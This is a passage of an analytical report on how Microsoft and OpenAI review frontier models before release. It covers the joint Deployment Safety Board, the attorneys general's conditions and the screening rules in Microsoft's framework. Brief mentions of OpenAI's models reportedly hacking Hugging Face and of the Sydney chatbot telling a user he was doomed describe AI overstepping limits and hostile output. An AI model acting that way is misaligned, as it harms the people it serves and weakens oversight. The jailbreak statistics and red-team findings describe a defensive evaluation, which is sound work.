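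Observers call the AGI clause dead because of that phrase about technology progress. Ars Technica describes it as an "apparent reference" to the clause. Willison writes that, "as far as I can tell", it declares the clause dead, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so this is an inference, but a strong one for the revenue share, because it is hard to see what "technology progress" could mean here other than AGI. The phrase applies only to the revenue share, but the same announcement ended exclusivity, the other large commercial term that depended on AGI.

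In the earlier example, an AGI declaration on 1 January 2028 would no longer affect the payments. Microsoft would receive $10 billion a year through 2030, a total of $30 billion, unless the cap stopped the payments sooner. If the revenue share had been due to run until 2032, Microsoft gave up two years of payments in return for certainty about the rest. OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by reaching AGI.

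The companies said the change would make their partnership simpler and more predictable. OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public may have been another reason, though neither company has said so. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the filing on 8 June, six weeks after the amendment. A fifth of a company's revenue is a large amount to leave to an unnamed panel applying an unpublished definition, and buyers of the shares would probably have wanted to know much more about both.

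The amendment leaves open whether the panel still exists. Under the October terms, a panel verdict confirming AGI would also have ended Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods, and the companies have not announced whether that rule survives. If it does, OpenAI still has a reason to declare AGI before the end of 2030, when the research rights were due to expire anyway. A verified declaration would no longer affect revenue, but it would end access to OpenAI's confidential methods for Microsoft, a competitor that is now building its own frontier models.

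## Who checked OpenAI's models before Microsoft released them, and who checks them now?

From 2021, a joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before release, and Microsoft then ran its own review of the products it built on them. It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent now oversees OpenAI and can halt a release under conditions OpenAI agreed to with two state attorneys general. The committee has no power over the models that Microsoft itself trains.

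### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's (2023) policy statement for the UK government's AI Safety Summit gives the fullest official description of the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them to. They jointly defined "capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model had to be reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. By October 2023, when Microsoft made the statement, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

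Staff prepared detailed files for each review on how the companies had looked for, measured and tried to reduce risks. Their methods included adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Outside evaluators contributed in some cases.

The review also included "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. But someone must have already tested the model to know that it had crossed a threshold and needed a review. Microsoft did not explain who did this. It was probably OpenAI, which had each model first, so the board may have depended on OpenAI to bring it the models that needed review.

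Microsoft did not publish the thresholds, the names of the board's members, how many seats each company had, or what happened when they disagreed. The statement describes a review but does not mention a veto. Later accounts refer to the board "approving" things, so it could apparently withhold approval, but nothing public shows that a refusal was binding on either company.

After the joint review, Microsoft evaluated the model again inside the product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, a chatbot that ran partly on GPT-4, Microsoft and OpenAI first attacked the bare model together. A team of experts then attacked the application over numerous rounds, and other testers used it as ordinary customers would. Microsoft added output filters, standing instructions to the model and references to sources. It also limited the number of exchanges in a session because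 long conversations could drift. Microsoft planned to have its AI Red Team, a group of professional attackers separate from the model and product teams, test every generative AI product it rated high-risk.

Microsoft has since added to this second layer. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a tool, released in March 2024, that detects and blocks prompt injection, in which hidden text in a document or web page hijacks the model. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a team that advises staff on sensitive and higher-risk uses. Measures like these can make a product safer, but they don't change what the model can do. A filter that stops Copilot from explaining how to make a toxin does nothing if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. The companies were supposed to consider the model itself at the joint board stage.

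### The test in India

On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney, which had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what users of the new Bing saw the following February. Microsoft then confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of Bing's chatbot. A spokesperson described Sydney as a feature "based on earlier models" that Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. Semafor criticised the company for not revealing the Indian test at first.

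The spokesperson did not mention GPT-4. Windows Central reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the report's allegations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval for the test.

These accounts of the model are compatible, since Microsoft could have started with older models in 2020 and added GPT-4 by late 2022. In that case, members of the public were talking to GPT-4 about four months before OpenAI released it.

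The companies may have disagreed about whether a small trial needed approval. Microsoft's 2023 statement requires a review before "first release", and a product team could argue that a limited test in one country is not a release. That would be a poor reading for safety purposes, since the users in India had no more protection than later users. If Kokotajlo is right, the case also shows how little the board could enforce, because Microsoft had a working copy of the model on its own servers and could switch it on without asking anyone at OpenAI.

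### The disputes over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI's directors did not always receive accurate reports of the joint board's decisions. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

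This is the best public evidence that the board's approval was not automatic, although it is unclear from the summary whether the board had rejected the other two enhancements or not yet considered them. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" at OpenAI (reported in Fortune, 2024).

The other known dispute seems to concern GPT-4 Turbo, an updated and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, less than two weeks after Microsoft described the board to the British government. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified about the dispute in a video deposition shown to the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 6 May 2026. According to The Verge (2026), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department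 had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel.

The Verge's report calls the model only one of OpenAI's GPT models. The link to GPT-4 Turbo comes from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom that Molo contended Altman had released that model without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo's account was true, so his answer is not evidence for it.

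It is unclear whether the model skipped the review, and the jury's verdict does not resolve this. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk planned to appeal. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and the jury could have rejected that claim whatever it thought of the review.

Reports also differ on whose board this was. The Verge calls it the company's deployment safety board, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, calls it internal. This board has the same name as the joint board, so the two are very likely the same. If so, skipping the review would also have excluded Microsoft from the safety decision on a model it was going to sell.

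Disputes like this are likely when a capability threshold determines which models need review. If GPT-4 Turbo was no more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI could have argued in good faith that the earlier review covered it. But a cheaper model also makes large-scale misuse cheaper, and new training can weaken old safeguards without making the model more capable. Requiring at least a short review of every new version would have avoided the dispute. Murati made a narrower complaint, testifying that Altman had attributed to the lawyers a decision they had not made.

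Toner was a little less critical of the board in her own deposition. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, she said its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry because nobody has a clear-cut way to test them for safety, a difficulty that an honest and well-run board would also have faced.

### Does the board still exist?

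No public source shows whether the Deployment Safety Board survived the restructuring of October 2025. The companies' published summary of their new agreement does not mention it, and neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from Microsoft's framework of the same title. OpenAI's document describes how the company reviews its models to comply with Californian and European rules, and it names several reviewers, none of them from Microsoft. This is only weak evidence that the board is gone, because OpenAI wrote the document to show regulators how it meets its own duties and had little reason to describe an arrangement with a partner.

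Microsoft still builds products on OpenAI's models, so it has good reason to want to see their risks early. But the companies' interests have changed since 2021. Microsoft now trains competing models, and the files for a joint review would show a rival what OpenAI's next model can do. Since April 2026, OpenAI has also been free to sell all its products through other cloud providers. If Amazon sells the same model, a board with only Microsoft and OpenAI on it would give one distributor a say over what another may offer. The companies could solve this by limiting the board to Microsoft's own products, but it would then cover far less than the board Microsoft described in 2023.

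### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring put it under a different kind of oversight, by state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Its nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states could have gone to court to block the change. On 27 October 2025, one day before the Microsoft agreement, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that set out the conditions under which the state would not object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published similar conditions.

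The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control of the new for-profit company. When the for-profit's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's directors had formed the committee in 2024 to advise them on the risks of powerful AI, Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Under the conditions, the committee can also require safeguards on a model and can halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

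OpenAI's framework sorts models into risk tiers. A model reaches the second tier for chemical and biological weapons, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The framework allows OpenAI to release such a model if its staff add filters and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the committee disagreed, it could still demand stronger filters or stop the launch.

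How well this works depends on what the committee knows. OpenAI's earlier directors had the power to fire the chief executive and used it, but Natasha McCauley, who sat on that board with Toner, testified that they doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. The committee will also rely mostly on OpenAI's staff for test results. In its framework, OpenAI promises to show the committee any material changes to that framework, but doesn't explain how a model of doubtful safety would reach the committee. OpenAI refers to a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, for details of deployment decisions.

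The committee's independence is also open to question. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site that grades the company on its promises, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to add a director who served only the nonprofit, and Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

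The site dismisses this appointment as closer to public relations than to governance, since it came soon after OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face. This seems too harsh, because Christiano's expertise is useful whatever the motive for choosing him. But the overlap is a weakness, because the nine shared directors have to protect the mission in one role and look after a company with investors in the other.

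None of this binds Microsoft, which did not sign OpenAI's memorandum with California. The attorneys general could impose conditions on OpenAI because it was turning a charity's assets into a business, while Microsoft has always been a for-profit company. The committee has authority over OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, but OpenAI does not control Microsoft.

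The committee can affect Microsoft indirectly, by holding back a model that Microsoft hoped to sell. But Microsoft has rights to the weights of OpenAI's models through 2032, and the public terms do not specify whether those rights cover a model whose release the committee has halted. OpenAI might argue that it owes Microsoft nothing until a model is ready for release, and Microsoft might argue that its rights cover OpenAI's models in general. The contract may well settle this, but if it does not, Microsoft could in principle sell a model that OpenAI's committee had judged too dangerous to release.

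### From OpenAI's training run to Copilot

If OpenAI started training a new frontier model today and Microsoft later built it into Copilot, OpenAI's own staff would be the main reviewers during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers or completed tasks. OpenAI says it is working towards a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear engineers write. Its guidelines are a first draft that it has not yet turned into a formal framework.

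A few outsiders can now look at this work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which test or study AI models. Their assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended). OpenAI has published protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors have closer access than most outside testers, but OpenAI did not ask them to approve its models.

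OpenAI may then use the model internally before selling it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, treats this as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. The legal framework covers models OpenAI has released externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. It isn't clear which category applies when OpenAI gives Microsoft an unreleased model under the licence.

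Before releasing a model externally, OpenAI runs automated tests that approximate real dangers. A low score can rule out a higher risk tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached one, so OpenAI also uses expert testers and sometimes outside evaluators. It has in the past treated a model as having reached a tier that it could not rule out. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland also oversee the process. The Safety and Security Committee can then allow the release, attach conditions to it or stop it.

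If the joint board still exists, it reviews the model when Microsoft receives it. Microsoft's product teams test Copilot with the new model, and its AI Red Team attacks the product if Microsoft rates it high-risk. Microsoft may also apply its own Frontier Governance Framework.

### From Microsoft's training run to Copilot

MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model that Microsoft announced in June 2026, would go through a much shorter review process before reaching Copilot. The table compares it with GPT-4 and the imagined new OpenAI model. It shows who is responsible for each review under the companies' published policies, which may differ from what happened in practice.

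| Reviewer | GPT-4 in Bing Chat, 2023 | New OpenAI model in Copilot, late 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 in Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own testers and advisers | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Did not exist yet | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Did not exist yet | Yes, as a pilot | No |
| Joint Deployment Safety Board | Yes | Unknown | No known role |
| Microsoft's product reviewers and AI Red Team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
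| Outside experts chosen by Microsoft | Not promised | Not promised | Promised for "highly capable" models |

No one who works for OpenAI or answers to its Foundation reviews Microsoft's own MAI models, and the attorneys general's conditions do not apply to them. The remaining permanent reviewers all work for Microsoft, which trained the models and wants to sell them. When Microsoft's staff review an OpenAI model, they have less reason to defend it because another company built it, and they can send it back or choose a competitor's model. To object to an MAI model, they would have to tell colleagues that a very expensive project is not ready.

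Microsoft also loses a check on its own behaviour. The joint board formally gave OpenAI a say in when Microsoft could give the public access to a frontier model. The Indian test suggests that OpenAI's say was weak, but someone outside Microsoft was entitled to object, and at least one OpenAI employee noticed the problem and eventually made it public. If Microsoft tested an unreleased MAI model on users in the same way, no other company would have a right to be consulted.

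The most promising replacement is in the last row of the table. In its 2023 statement, Microsoft wrote that it was building the capacity to have one or more independent experts attack any "new and highly capable foundation models" it might train. These tests would take place before release and cover dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The promise has more practical effect now, because Microsoft's contract in 2023 kept it from training very large models. But Microsoft did not define "highly capable", so a medium-sized model such as MAI-Thinking-1 may or may not qualify. Microsoft would also choose the experts, and it did not promise to follow their advice.

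Microsoft has since asked for stricter rules than these. Its December policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), calls for independent assessment by qualified third parties and compulsory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. A medium-sized model would probably be exempt from government testing, but the larger models that Suleyman's team plans to build might not be. Until governments pass such a law, Microsoft can apply the same standard voluntarily by inviting outside assessors to examine its next MAI model during training, as OpenAI has begun to do with its own models.

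## Does Microsoft's framework cover the models it builds itself?

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework has covered the company's own frontier models since its first version in February 2025, but it is less clear which models count as frontier. In February 2026 Microsoft replaced its own criteria with the scope of the new frontier AI laws. That scope probably excludes MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model.

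Under the framework, Microsoft first screens a model with general benchmarks, which it calls a leading indicator assessment. If the model shows "frontier capabilities", testers carry out a deeper capability assessment and rate the model from low to critical on dangers such as help with biological weapons. Only models that enter the screening can receive a rating, so the framework's coverage depends heavily on the entry conditions.

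### Did Microsoft write the framework for OpenAI's models?

The framework's text suggests that Microsoft wrote it with its own models in mind, even though its contract with OpenAI still restricted its own AI work in early 2025. In the 2025 version, Microsoft planned to test models during pre-training, the long first stage of training, and to pause development if it could not reduce a risk enough. Only the company that trains a model can do either. Both versions refer to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models", and in the 2026 version Microsoft added that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft".

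The framework grew out of voluntary commitments about frontier AI that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. Microsoft made them more than a year before its contract with OpenAI allowed it to develop frontier models itself. In practice, though, Microsoft probably had few models of its own in 2025 that were large enough to need screening.

The framework most likely requires nothing for a third-party model that Microsoft hosts without changing its weights, such as an OpenAI model offered through Azure, though Microsoft's general AI governance programme, including its product reviews, still applies. The 2025 wording left room to argue that Microsoft had to screen such a model, because the conditions applied to "any model" that Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities, whoever had trained it. The 2026 wording makes this much harder to argue. It mentions third-party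 models only where Microsoft fine-tunes them heavily, and that rule would add very little if Microsoft already had to screen every frontier model it hosts. The laws that now set the framework's scope also place their main duties on the developer, which in this example is OpenAI.

This is a sensible division of labour, since a second full round of tests would mostly repeat OpenAI's. But it leaves a gap, because Microsoft can make a hosted model more capable without changing the weights, by connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. An unchanged OpenAI model stays outside the screen however much tooling Microsoft adds. Microsoft clearly knows that these techniques can make a model more capable, since its framework asks testers to use both when they look for the full abilities of a model under deeper assessment.

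### How the entry conditions changed

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition for screening | Microsoft's teams are optimising the model for frontier capabilities, or Microsoft expects it to have them | The model is in scope of frontier laws, such as the EU AI Act and the Californian and New York acts |
| Compute condition | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training | Only what the laws set: 10²⁵ in the EU, 10²⁶ in the two states |
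| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's compute |
| Definition of "frontier capabilities" | Given | None |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risk profile |

Microsoft says in its change log that it revised the framework to align with the new laws and the EU's code of practice. The new conditions are stricter for large models because the EU's threshold is a tenth of Microsoft's old one and counts all of training, whereas the old one counted only pre-training.

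The new conditions are looser for smaller models because Microsoft deleted the one based on intent. Before training began, that condition could catch a compact model that a team had designed to be unusually capable. It was hard to enforce, like the contract's old bar on pursuing AGI, because a team could avoid the screen by describing its model as built for efficiency. The 2025 version also had a condition based on compute, which is easier to check, so each condition made up for some of the other's weakness. Microsoft could have added the laws to the list of conditions without removing anything.

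Microsoft had good reasons to distrust compute as a measure. In the 2025 version, it called the link between pre-training compute and performance imperfect, and promised to revisit its compute figure as training became more efficient and as models gained ability from thinking longer during use. Microsoft dropped this warning from the 2026 version, although the laws that replaced its figure also rely mainly on compute.

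The new scope also depends on decisions outside Microsoft's control. If a legislature repeals its law or raises the threshold, the framework covers fewer models even if its text stays the same. The scope may also depend on where Microsoft sells a model. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the EU's threshold but not the American ones, so the framework might never cover it if Microsoft kept it out of Europe.

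#### The fine-tuning rule

Microsoft also screens any model, its own or someone else's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. If Microsoft does not know the base model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a very large amount of compute for fine-tuning, close to half of what Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1.

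A much smaller run could make a model more dangerous. Suppose Microsoft took an OpenAI model with 100 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens so that it refused fewer requests. This would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, or about 1/55,000 of the amount that triggers a screen. The compute threshold is designed to catch large increases in ability, and it would miss a small fine-tuning run that removes a safeguard. Microsoft does promise to reassess models that have already had a deeper assessment after any significant fine-tuning that might affect the tracked dangers. That promise would not cover an OpenAI model that never entered the framework.

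#### The missing definition

In 2025 Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as "a significant jump in performance beyond the existing capability frontier" in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of the six abilities that the screen measures. The 2026 version of the framework does not define the term, but Microsoft still sends "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities" to the deeper assessment.

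The old definition was a poor one for a company that was trying to catch up. A Microsoft model that equalled the best from OpenAI or Anthropic would not have gone beyond the frontier, so it would not have qualified even if all three could help someone make a weapon. Such a model might add little risk, since criminals could already use the others, but only if Microsoft's safeguards were as good as its competitors'. If they were weaker, criminals would choose Microsoft's model because it was easier to misuse.

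The definition was therefore a bad rule, but Microsoft dropped it without replacing it. Microsoft's staff can now apply a stricter or looser standard than before, and outsiders can't tell which.

### What the screen measures

Microsoft screens a model during pre-training, at the end of pre-training and before deployment. In 2026 it added a fourth screen after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. This is an improvement, because reasoning models gain much of their ability at that stage. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report, states that the model had seen no examples of step-by-step reasoning from other models before reinforcement learning began, and that it developed the skill over thousands of training steps. A screen at the end of pre-training would have missed most of that. The added screen also comes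 before staff start using the finished model internally, if Microsoft runs it promptly. Microsoft then rescreens models in scope at least every six months, since new tools and further fine-tuning can improve them.

The screen covers six general abilities, which Microsoft regards as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long documents
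- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

The framework sets three conditions for choosing a benchmark, but it does not name the benchmarks or give a pass mark. A benchmark must measure an advanced general ability instead of an application such as predicting financial markets, and it must have enough questions that random variation in the model's answers does not distort the score. It must also be far from saturated, by which Microsoft means that the best models typically score below 70%.

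The 70% rule is meant to ensure that a test can still show a jump in ability. If the best model already scores 97%, a much better one can gain at most three points. But scores on new tests now rise quickly. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, appeared in January 2025, a month before the framework. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it, reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. The test easily met Microsoft's condition when the framework began but has probably stopped meeting it, although the word "typically" leaves some room when only the very best models score above 70%.

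Microsoft's own results show how few familiar tests remain. The table matches one published benchmark to each ability, but only as an illustration, because Microsoft has not published the list it uses for screening. The scores come from the technical report and date from about June 2026. Microsoft compared the models against different sets of rivals.

| Ability | Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Best rival shown | Best score below 70%? |
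|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 85% | 87% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | No |
| Science and mathematics | GPQA Diamond | 84.2% | 92.8% (GPT-5.4) | No |
| Long context | LongBench v2 | 61% | 66% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only rival) | Yes |
| Spatial understanding | No result in the main comparisons | – | – | – |
| Autonomy and tools | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) | No |
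| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8% | 58.6% (Kimi K2.6) | Yes |

Microsoft AI compared the model with its rivals on eight science, mathematics and coding benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, was the only one on which every model scored below 70%. If Microsoft follows its own rule, it has to keep replacing its tests, and each replacement makes new models harder to compare with older ones.

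The 70% rule also no longer fits the screen's purpose. Microsoft kept the rule but deleted the 2025 definition that made it sensible, which was based on whether a model had moved ahead of its rivals. Unsaturated tests are best for measuring that, but a saturated test can still help show whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. For example, a score of 95% on graduate-level science questions would be a good reason to check for weapons risks, even if five other models scored the same.

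Testing for the dangers directly would be better. In 2025 Microsoft intended to move the screen towards direct tests as they matured, and it repeated this a year later in almost the same words. Direct tests would also work better for specialised models. A model trained mainly on biology, for instance, might do badly at software and spatial puzzles but still provide a worrying amount of information about viruses.

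### How much compute did MAI-Thinking-1 take?

Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 on a base model called MAI-Base-1. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that the network contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. In the relevant layers, MAI-Base-1 uses eight of 512 experts at a time. It has 962 billion parameters in total, but only 34.7 billion are active for any one token. Only the active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so they are the ones that belong in the formula:

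6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second factor is the number of active parameters, and the third is the 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text. Using the total parameter count instead would wrongly give about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and put the model above every threshold. Microsoft then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, science and coding. This adds about 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of roughly 7 × 10²⁴.

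The hardware figures in the same report provide an independent check. Microsoft used about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, each rated at 2.5 × 10¹� operations per second, and ran them at about 20% of that speed. Failures and other overheads took 51 hours, a tenth of the total time, leaving about 459 productive hours. Multiplying these numbers gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using 8,192 chips, the exact figure for the previous version of the model. The two methods agree to within about 10%.

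Post-training compute is harder to estimate because the technical report does not appear to give a total. The report describes the largest reinforcement-learning job, which used 4,864 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Of these, 4,096 generated the model's attempts at problems and 768 updated its parameters. If all the chips had run at the GB200's rated speed and the same 20% utilisation, they would have taken about two weeks to add the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that separates the model from the EU's threshold. The 768 that updated parameters would have taken about three months on their own.

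The first figure is probably too short, because chips that generate text usually do much less arithmetic than their rating allows. The second is longer than the time available. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, Microsoft first used the training data in March 2026 and released the model on 2 June. MAI-Thinking-1's training compute was therefore probably below 10²⁵ FLOP at release, but close enough that post-training has to be considered. The total depends partly on whether it includes the compute used to generate attempts, and on how much of the training of earlier versions is counted toward this one.

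The version on sale in Europe may have taken more compute to train than the one in the technical report. Microsoft placed the model on the EU market on 12 August, and the data summary includes datasets collected as late as July, after the original release. The summary gives the size of the training text only as more than 10 trillion tokens and does not give the compute.

### Would either version have required a screen?

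MAI-Thinking-1 used about 7% of the 10²⁶ FLOP that would have triggered a screen under the 2025 compute condition. Whether it met the condition about intent is less clear. Microsoft's superintelligence team built the model as a step towards much more capable systems and trained it intensively in two of the six abilities, mathematics and software engineering. But Microsoft AI presents it as strong for its size and writes that "it does not lead the field". Under the strict definition, a team that aims to match larger models with a smaller one is not aiming for a jump beyond the frontier. A cautious reviewer would have screened it anyway, because a team cannot know before training how well a new method will work.

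Under the 2026 version, the laws probably do not bring the model into scope unless post-training took it past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine-tuning rule, which applies to Microsoft's own models as well as other companies', might bring it into scope. The threshold for that rule is a third of MAI-Base-1's compute, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Microsoft counts reinforcement learning as fine-tuning, the model may have reached that threshold before the EU's. The framework lists fine-tuning as one kind of post-training improvement but doesn't explain whether the original post-training of a new model counts.

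The framework most likely did not require Microsoft to screen its flagship reasoning model, though Microsoft may have done so voluntarily.

### What Microsoft has published about the model's safety

Microsoft AI describes its safety work on MAI-Thinking-1 in detail. During training, a reward model that predicts human preferences scored the model's answers. An audit found that 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy still received at least three points out of five, because people can like a well-written answer even when it is harmful. Microsoft therefore gave the lowest possible reward to any answer that broke the policy.

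The company then tested whether the finished model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. It compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight areas and reported a better balance in five, with the largest gains in weapons, self-harm and politics. Microsoft also tried about 9,500 "jailbreak" prompts, designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. Simple tricks worked 4.4% of the time, combinations of tricks 17.6%, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies 26.8%. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models had similar rates, between 25.1% and 32.3% for the adaptive attacks. Those results include the safety filters of the companies that run the models, so the comparison does not isolate the models themselves.

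Human testers also attacked the model throughout its development. Microsoft AI's own red team ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each with five to ten turns of conversation. Across the problems Microsoft gave the highest priority, the attack success rate fell by about 22% between the first measurements and the final version. This is a relative figure, and the report does not give the starting rate. If half of the attacks had worked at first, 39% would still have worked at the end.

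Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside vendors found further weaknesses. For example, the model gave answers in Yoruba, Khmer and four other languages that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft added training data in those languages and reports that this closed much of the gap. This is good evidence that reviewers outside the model team had some effect.

These tests mostly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, while the framework rates whether it is capable of fulfilling them. This matters because more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks got past the refusals, and what an attacker gains then depends on the model's capabilities. The technical report describes tests of dangerous capabilities, and of "uplift" (how much more a person can do with the model than without it), as "out of scope for this release". It does include a cybersecurity benchmark, on which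 the model did about as well as Sonnet 4.6 or better, but that benchmark measures whether a model writes insecure code by accident, not how skilled it is at breaking into other people's systems.

Microsoft AI's own red-teaming also did not cover the model's use of tools as an agent. This omission is strange because Microsoft trained the model extensively to edit files and run commands. Microsoft's Azure catalogue entry, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), recommends the model for reading code, running tests and fixing bugs, but warns that Microsoft has not evaluated it for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls.

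Microsoft could reasonably argue that it didn't need to run the dangerous-capability tests because more capable models from other companies were already on the market, so a weaker one was unlikely to give criminals anything new. But general benchmarks support this argument only indirectly. MAI-Thinking-1 was well behind GPT-5.4 at using a computer terminal and much closer to it at repairing software, and it could be ahead or behind at a specific dangerous task such as designing toxins. Even a few direct tests would have been more convincing.

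Microsoft has a separate safety check for MAI models outside the framework. According to the technical report, every candidate for release must pass a fixed set of safety tests and must not do worse than the last accepted version. Microsoft bases the pass mark on how safe its recent models became before they began to refuse too many harmless requests or lose quality, so the standard changes with what the company can build. This works well for steady improvement, but it can't replace a fixed limit, because a whole generation of models could become more dangerous while the best of them still passed.

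#### The missing risk classification

In both versions of the framework, Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification, along with its capabilities, limitations and relevant evaluations. The technical report's chapters on evaluation and red-teaming don't rate MAI-Thinking-1 as low, medium, high or critical risk. Neither does Microsoft AI's launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), which discusses safety mainly in terms of balancing it with helpfulness. The Azure entry doesn't give a rating either, but it refers to a numbered section of what seems to be a longer model card, which may contain more.

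Microsoft has not necessarily broken a promise. It classifies a model only after a deeper assessment, so if MAI-Thinking-1 did not have to be screened, there was no classification to publish. But outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, or whether Microsoft screened the model and found no frontier capabilities, or rated it and did not release the result. Microsoft could have resolved this with one sentence in the technical report stating whether the framework applied and why.

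### Microsoft's newer models

In October 2026 Microsoft AI announced a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2, in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips.

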